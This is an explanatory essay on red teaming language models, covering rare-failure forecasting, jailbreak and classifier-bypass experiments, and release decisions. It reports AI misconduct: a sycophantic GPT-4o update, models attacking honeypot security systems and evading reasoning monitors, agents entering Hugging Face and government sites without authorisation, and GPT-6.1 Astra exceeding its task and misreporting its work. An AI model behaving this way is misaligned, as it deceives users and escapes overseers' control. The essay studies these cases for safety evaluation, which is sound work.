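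A small test can show how close a model came to failing, as well as whether it failed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this 1 in 1,000 the question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test would probably record only a refusal and miss this probability.

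The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then look at the riskiest questions. With 1,000 test questions, a developer can estimate how risky the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000 are. The top 1 in 100,000 is probably missing from the test altogether. Jones and colleagues estimate it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to judge how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 question in n reaches, then for large n:

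−ln(−ln p(n)) ≈ a × ln n + b

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend the line. Along that line, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The following figures are invented and, for simplicity, use two measured points instead of ten.

| How rare the question is | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
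| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Neither measured risk looks alarming, but the developer should expect about one question in 100,000 to get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries. The line is only an approximation that holds when the riskiest questions follow a statistical pattern called a Gumbel tail.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of these questions and compared them with much larger sets. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts came that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some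 forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions' scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would succeed on more than half of tries.

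Small risks can also add up even when no single question stands out. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

Forecasts can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues imagined a team that could buy either many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Using the forecasts, the team would have picked the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% if it had always chosen the option that won more often. When the choice made a very large difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

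The method assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. That assumption fails when an attacker adapts to the model or a user finds a new use for it. A forecast is therefore good for estimating failures on similar questions, but a red team is still needed to look for failures on different ones. Jones and colleagues note that a direct search can also turn up failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

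Researchers have since worked on estimating these probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects the estimate for the steering. Estimating the risk from a particular question then takes far fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance might be split into five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could use the resulting estimates.

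### Failures that nobody had listed

All of these calculations require someone to decide first what counts as a failure. A new product may fail in ways nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could listen and speak as well as read and write. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, more than 100 outside testers worked on it from March to June. Ten of them started with early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. By the last phase, 65 were talking to near-final versions through the phone app.

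The testing found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as an example of red teaming discovering a new kind of risk. Futurism suggested that noise in the user's speech might trigger the imitation. A test that graded only the words of an answer would have missed the problem, since the words could be fine.

Bing Chat is a harder case for this view of red teaming. Microsoft opened a limited preview on 7 February 2023, after its two rounds of testing, and within about a week users were having conversations that went badly wrong. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to the chatbot for more than two hours and came away "deeply unsettled". In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended.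 Microsoft said this was partly because very long sessions confused the model. It also said it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chat for entertainment and general discovery of the world.

Roose's conversation was unusual. He acknowledged in his column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, that most people would probably use Bing for simpler things such as homework and shopping. A random sample of chats would have contained few like his. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

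That seems too strong. A tester can keep a conversation going for two hours, and length is an obvious thing to vary. Fortune (2023) also reported that an earlier version had behaved in much the same way months before, towards a user in India named Gupta. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the idea "a futile and desperate attempt". Microsoft's testers may have missed the behaviour, or the company may have underestimated it. The case supports searching for unusual inputs, but it also shows that two rounds of red teaming can leave a serious weakness that users find in days.

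### What 38,961 attacks found

Two experiments from 2022 show what early searches could and couldn't do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, in which Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers to attack its models. Each worker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful, usually over one to four exchanges. After every message, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

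The workers didn't know they were testing four kinds of model, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Two of the four kinds relied on a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to recognise harmful answers, using the workers' choices.

| Kind of model | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, apart from one example conversation to show the format | No harder to attack at larger sizes |
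| Prompted | 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Filtered | The model writes 16 answers, and the scoring model picks the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, often because it gave evasive answers |
| Further trained | Training to earn good marks from the scoring model | Harder to attack at larger sizes, according to the scoring model |

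The result for the prompted model is the best evidence here for red teaming. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had found the example conversations surprisingly effective at reducing offensive answers, but the examples made no clear difference when people tried to get around them. Ganguli and colleagues thought the fixed questions might have been less adversarial.

The success ratings were fairly subjective. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

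The number of attacks also overstates their variety. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, though the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the further-trained model would behave badly when asked to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the workers' collection. Developers now use models to write many more attacks, but a larger number alone wouldn't have supplied the idea of role-playing. No one could tell what share of the models' weaknesses the workers had found, because researchers can measure that only by planting flaws they already know about.

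### Redwood's attempt to train failures away

Redwood's experiment also tried to remove the failures. Ziegler and colleagues chose a simple task. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

After training the classifier on ordinary examples, the team attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote stories that described injuries but fooled the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those stories. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. In one story that fooled the original classifier, a character insisted he was fine while a friend told him to look at his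 hand, calling it "your only one".

Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The classifier's performance on ordinary stories didn't visibly change. The team collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. These counts are too small to determine whether the attacks made the classifier safer in ordinary use, and a useful comparison would have required a test set many times larger. But searching for failures was much faster than sampling. People had to label each of the 100,033 examples at least twice to find two or three failures, while a contractor with the tool could find one in under half an hour. This comparison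 somewhat favors the search, because many of the contractors' examples were borderline and only hinted at an injury.

Much of the classifier's reliability came from a strict threshold. The team set it to block anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. Readers still liked the stories that got through about as much as unfiltered ones, so the strict threshold did little harm in this task. It would do more harm in a product where people need an answer to a particular question.

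Redwood's researchers soon said that their first announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the final classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting much better at recognising injuries. Contractors had often repeated simple tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks. The researchers thought that more frequent retraining, and rewards for finding blatant failures, might have worked better. They didn't conclude that the approach was hopeless, since the classifier was small and they had made mistakes in training it.

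### Fixing a case and fixing the class

If the classifier learned the contractors' style, Redwood's result supports a common objection to red teaming. A developer may fix the failures that a red team found but leave many similar ones unfixed, so the model is hardly safer.

The two experiments suggest that retraining a model on the failures found helps somewhat. Redwood's later classifiers were better at catching attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that retraining had missed rather than new ones it had created. Anthropic's further-trained models also resisted attacks better as they got larger, but the scoring model that measured this had also been used to train them. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

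A developer can also put a safeguard outside the model, where it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. To prevent voice imitation, OpenAI uses a program that checks GPT-4o's speech while the model is speaking and stops the conversation if the voice is wrong. OpenAI says the model still has the weakness. In the company's tests, the program caught every meaningful change of voice, whatever the cause, though it sometimes cut off harmless conversations that weren't in English. The approach works because a wrong voice is easy to recognise, but bad medical advice is much harder to catch this way.

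Microsoft prevented long conversations with Bing by limiting each session to five questions, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports that the limit later rose from six to ten. Such a limit prevents every failure that requires a longer conversation, including those nobody has found, but it also prevents harmless long conversations.

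Ziegler and colleagues measured how long people need to find a new failure. Whichever repair a developer chooses, that time is a better guide to other failures of the same kind than rerunning the old attacks. Redwood's training doubled the time to 26 minutes, but someone with the same tool could still expect to find about nine failures in four hours.

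## The case for red teaming as evidence for release decisions

Several large developers, and the government institutes that test their models, value red teaming mainly as evidence for deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold a model. For example, a filter on fan fiction might be good enough if it takes twenty-six minutes to bypass, but if someone could get a chatbot's help with a biological weapon in that time, it would be a good reason to delay the launch.

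The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, in many cases before release, and tells the developers what it finds. It doesn't approve releases, which remain the developers' responsibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research, another external tester.

### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

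Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's abilities to the protections it needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that companies commit to stop developing a model if worrying abilities appear before the protections are ready. They also intend to test the model at stated times, and thoroughly enough not to underestimate its abilities.

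OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

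Testers therefore have to find out whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards work. They measure the ability with the safeguards off, giving the model good tools and plenty of tries. They then test the safeguards by turning them on and trying to get the same help from the model. A half-hearted team will overlook things the model can do and ways around the safeguards, and both mistakes make the model look fit for release.

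OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold to a model called Astra, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

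Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. This score could not show whether Astra had reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the model might have seen the known ones in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. The last test came closest to the threshold's wording. Experts tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

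OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause harm. A malicious user might get its help with an attack, or it might do something unauthorised on its own. To test the first risk, OpenAI ran jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test the second, it set up honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model should leave alone. It gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

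OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after delaying parts of its development, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra-class models could sometimes evade the programs that monitor their written reasoning. It said this had mostly happened in tests where the model was told to try, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. A developer can thus respond to a finding by adding a safeguard, restricting the product or merely reporting the finding in the system card.

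### How much effort a jailbreak takes

At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one forbidden request in twelve still gets past the model's training, so OpenAI backs up the training with filters and monitoring. With enough work, an attacker may get past those too. AISI reported in December 2025 that in every system it had tested, it had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. This is more dangerous than a trick that works once, because someone building a weapon needs many answers.

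How long a red team needs to break a system is more useful to know than whether it can, which doesn't help anyone choose between systems if they all eventually fail. Anthropic and AISI have both measured the time needed.

Anthropic's first trial tested a pair of filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), on its Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow questions about ordinary chemistry but forbid questions about making chemical weapons. A language model then used the list to write many example requests and answers, and the researchers added versions in other languages and in the styles of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks what users ask, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway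 through.

The company then invited people to break the system, and later repeated the exercise with different versions of the filters.

| System tested | Effort | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours (estimated) | Use one method to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Nobody succeeded |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours (estimated) | Pass eight levels of forbidden questions | Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
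| Successor, published January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | Use one method to get answers to eight forbidden questions as detailed as an unprotected model's | Nobody succeeded |

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a model. These worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

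*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the question because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. A check that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The system refused just 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

The rule of three applies to hours as well as to single tests, provided that red teamers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate. No success in 3,000 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, and the public demonstration's one success in 3,700 hours is within that range. No success in 1,700 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 570 hours. The successor may well be stronger, but its trial was too short to show that.

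The hours are also very uneven in quality, yet the total counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. The 183 people in the first trial averaged about 16 hours each, and some presumably repeated ideas that others had tried. A large total can also accumulate quickly, as the public demonstration reached 3,700 hours in about a week.

AISI's figures avoid some of these problems because they measure how long its own experts needed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, roughly forty times as long. A yes-or-no test would have given both models the same result. AISI also found that protection varied greatly between companies and between kinds of request, so the biology result is weak evidence of how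 well the same model resists requests for help with fraud.

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak matters partly because a longer search gives other safeguards more time to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring closes a suspicious account after two hours. If a jailbreak takes 20 hours to find on average and success is equally likely at any moment, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of finding one before the account closes. If it takes 10 minutes on average, success is almost certain. An attacker who works through ten accounts has about a 63% chance of finding the slower jailbreak, but opening that many accounts takes effort and may attract attention.

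A second attacker may need far less than seven hours, however, because others can copy a working jailbreak in seconds once someone publishes it. A developer also has to learn of new jailbreaks quickly and block them, and OpenAI planned a round-the-clock response team for this when it released Astra. Attackers can use models too, as OpenAI did to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so a figure for human experts may overstate the work involved. A release rule based on hours would need to specify who is attacking, with what tools, and how recently the time was measured.

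Measuring how much effort an attack takes also makes sense only if there is an attacker. When a model misleads an ordinary user or exceeds its instructions without provocation, testers need to know how often this happens and how much harm it does. Two of OpenAI's best-documented release decisions concern failures of this kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the problem got past its checks.

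The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had run its standard tests, with generally good results, and had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its own experts had also talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

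OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the figures, and it went ahead with the launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval too eagerly will do well on measures of approval. Only the experts came close to seeing the problem, but they had given the company an impression rather than a finding. If someone had asked them to describe foolish plans to the old and new versions and count how often each one agreed, OpenAI might have decided differently.

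These sessions fell short of formal red teaming, which OpenAI reserved for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product. It had regarded this as a fairly subtle update. The case still supports open-ended testing by people, but it also shows how little such testing achieves when no one has defined how the results should affect the release decision. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

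### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and to use it to run ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

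*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one for each of these problems. The model was also too ready to go beyond a request without checking back with the user, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This fault may have been connected with an improvement, since persistence makes an agent more useful but becomes a problem when the agent meets a restriction. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

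The company had reason to worry about such behaviour that summer. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August but paused training again in September, the second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters reported that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI had disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Training resumed only in late October, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

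| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Evidence for release | Good results on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it | Less "laziness" and more persistence |
| Evidence against | Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Worse results than its predecessor on two evaluations, for staying within its task and for reporting its work |
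| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn within days | Shelved before its planned release |

The second decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise of 2025, since deception was among the problems it had said could block a launch. It also shows that companies do not always release a model regardless of what their tests find. But the two cases differ in too many ways to show that the promise explains the different decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra could act in users' accounts and files, where exceeding its instructions might do more damage than flattery. Its predecessor had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a strong model and the delay probably cost OpenAI less than it might have. OpenAI was also under pressure. Beaumont notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for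 the industry to slow down.

In 2025, people exploring the model freely noticed a possible problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable measurements. In 2026, two evaluations that compared a model with a predecessor helped stop a launch. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that evidence came from people or models searching for failures and how much from fixed tests. The shelving is therefore good evidence that testing before release can change a decision, but weaker evidence that red teaming did. To have the same effect, open-ended testers probably need to turn their discoveries into something the company can count, as the kitchenware shop did when it repeated the false claim of approval 40 times.

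Outsiders can't easily judge either decision. For GPT-4o they have OpenAI's own account, written after the problem had become obvious. For GPT-6.1 Astra they have a few sentences from Jain and press reports of the results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, welcomed the Astra decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders also hear least about the cases that would be most informative, in which a tester raised a concern, the company released the model, and nothing visibly went wrong.

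OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on "blocker deception", on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The tests had delayed the company's next step by only weeks.

### Who sets the threshold

A critic can reply that none of this binds anyone. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can change it afterwards. Under OpenAI's framework, someone has to judge when a risk is "sufficiently minimized" and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's leadership may also reject its safety group's advice.

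In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. A red team that finds a model alarmingly persuasive therefore no longer has a threshold to cite. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people use its models. The framework it published that month also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it would have to say so publicly.

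Sixteen months later, the company reached its Critical threshold for the first time and announced more changes within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two weeks of training had stopped, the largest planned run was on hold, and many research projects were waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard. By this account, the company was not simply loosening its rules to get a product out.

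The main reply to the critic is that a written threshold gives a company's staff and the public something to hold it to. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development as the framework required. Without the written commitment, OpenAI could more easily have continued development, and anyone who objected would have had a weaker case.

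Rules also have to change when tests reveal something new. OpenAI had no sycophancy test before April 2025 and added one afterwards. On the day OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward, before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was setting out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A ban on changing thresholds would have prevented these improvements as well as the retreats.

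The reply works well for changes to the published text, which outsiders can compare with the old version. It works less well for the judgement that a model falls just below a threshold, or that a safeguard is just good enough, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Fazl Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was pleased that OpenAI had stopped a release but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Some legal duties already apply, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those under the EU's AI Act separately from the voluntary rules. Outsiders who doubt a company's verdict on a voluntary threshold need the test results, or enough access to the model to repeat the tests.

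## The case that red teaming gives false reassurance

When a company announces that it has red-teamed a model, many people assume the model is safe. Critics call this security theatre, a name for precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made this criticism in 2024. They accepted that companies might use red teaming privately to make their products safer, but objected to companies and officials presenting such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every worry about AI.

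When a developer says it will red-team a model for safety, it is offering to measure how safe the model is, but listeners often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards (CSET, 2025). Red teaming alone doesn't make a model safer, because someone still has to fix the problems the testers found.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues compared public accounts of six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two generations of Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by type of harm and method of attack.

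A few exercises had a narrow goal, such as finding risks to national security. More often the organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour in general and hoped that testers would explore widely. But testers short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so a long list of successful attacks could cover only a small part of what might go wrong.

The papers had a similar imbalance. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only harms that depend on context and opinion, such as hate speech or pictures with blood in them, while 19 covered only harms that are unacceptable almost anywhere, such as leaking private data or writing phishing messages. The researchers also assumed different kinds of attacker. Some assumed a person who could only type messages to the model, while others assumed someone who could tamper with its training data or run large computer searches for weaknesses. A model that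 resists the first kind may have no defense against the second, yet its developer can say it was red-teamed after testing only the first.

Organisers have no standard for what to report. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic released its full set of attacks. None of the organisers gave the total cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell which problems the developer had fixed. Feffer and colleagues suspected that conflicts of interest might keep in-house testers from ever recommending that a launch be blocked, while outside testers might recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

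These six cases are all from 2023 or earlier, and the sample includes only publicly described exercises. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can now stop a release, though it isn't clear how much red teaming contributed to those results.

### A finished model on its own

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it, the people who use it and the organisation that built it. Better reporting wouldn't fix this. They propose seven stages of red teaming, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the design stage, for instance, a team would ask how users might rely on the system too much.

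When the kitchenware shop's exercise began, its agent could already pay refunds of up to £150 by itself. The testers found ways to cheat it, but nobody had asked them whether the agent should pay refunds without a human involved. A team that started earlier could have raised that question before the agent was given this power.

In CSET's cybersecurity example, how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Testers who have only the model can imitate the attacker's skill and use of the model, but they learn nothing about the network.

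Public exercises bring in more kinds of people, but usually at the same late stage. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and on observation of three public events. It points out that members of the public may test systems that companies have already built, but have no direct say in those still under development. It asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". According to the paper, the events still have some value because they teach people how these systems fail.

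Organisers of such events have doubts about in-house teams. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that these teams favour the developer's list of harms over the harms users would name.

Many researchers test models with ready-made collections of adversarial prompts, which have gaps too. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such collections. Nineteen focused on single messages, and only three studied longer conversations. Bing Chat's trouble in 2023 appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions, so a collection of single messages would almost certainly have missed it.

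Ten of the 22 participants reused existing prompt collections, and they usually adopted the collections' definitions of harm. One participant did check, and removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Another found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted largely of rewordings. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also noticed that participants rarely asked who would be harmed. Participants tested for a general user, not for a child or an elderly person, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about published collections than about teams inside large companies.

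According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), Sven Cattell, an organiser of DEF CON's AI Village, argued that red teaming doesn't account for "unknown unknowns". That is too sweeping, since OpenAI's testers did stumble on GPT-4o's tendency to imitate the user's voice. But they were talking freely to the whole product, and a fixed set of prompts graded by a program that reads only text could not have found it.

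### One set of answers, two success rates

Even when testers publish a number, its meaning depends on what they counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that the kitchenware shop is choosing between two models and wants one that won't help people write fake reviews. Its testers ask each model for 200 fake reviews. One grader counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while the other counts only reviews that someone could post and expect readers to believe.

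| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 120 | 150 |
| Jokes and other useless replies | 68 | 20 |
| Believable fake reviews | 12 | 30 |
| Success rate if anything but a refusal counts | 40% | 25% |
| Success rate if only a believable review counts | 6% | 15% |

The same 200 replies from Model A give a success rate of 40% or 6%, depending on the grading rule, and the choice of rule also changes which model the shop should buy. Both graders are right, because one measures whether the model resists the request and the other measures whether its help is of any use.

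Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found something similar with real models. They first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or left the decision to the program that graded the answers.

The researchers then gave eight automated graders from those papers the same answers to judge. The answers came from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, each attacked with the same 520 harmful requests. One researcher also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The graders that disagreed most about the models were a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark and OpenAI's moderation tool.

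| Grader | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers could have concluded that Llama 3 was the safer model if they used the HarmBench classifier, or the more dangerous one if they used the moderation tool. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the researcher counted as successes, nearly all of them misinformation such as fake news. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation. It also evaluates the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

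The moderation tool counted 5.6% of answers as successes, close to the researcher's 4.6%. But it missed 35 of the researcher's 48 successes and added 45 of its own, so only 13 of its 58 matched the researcher's. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the tool worked well.

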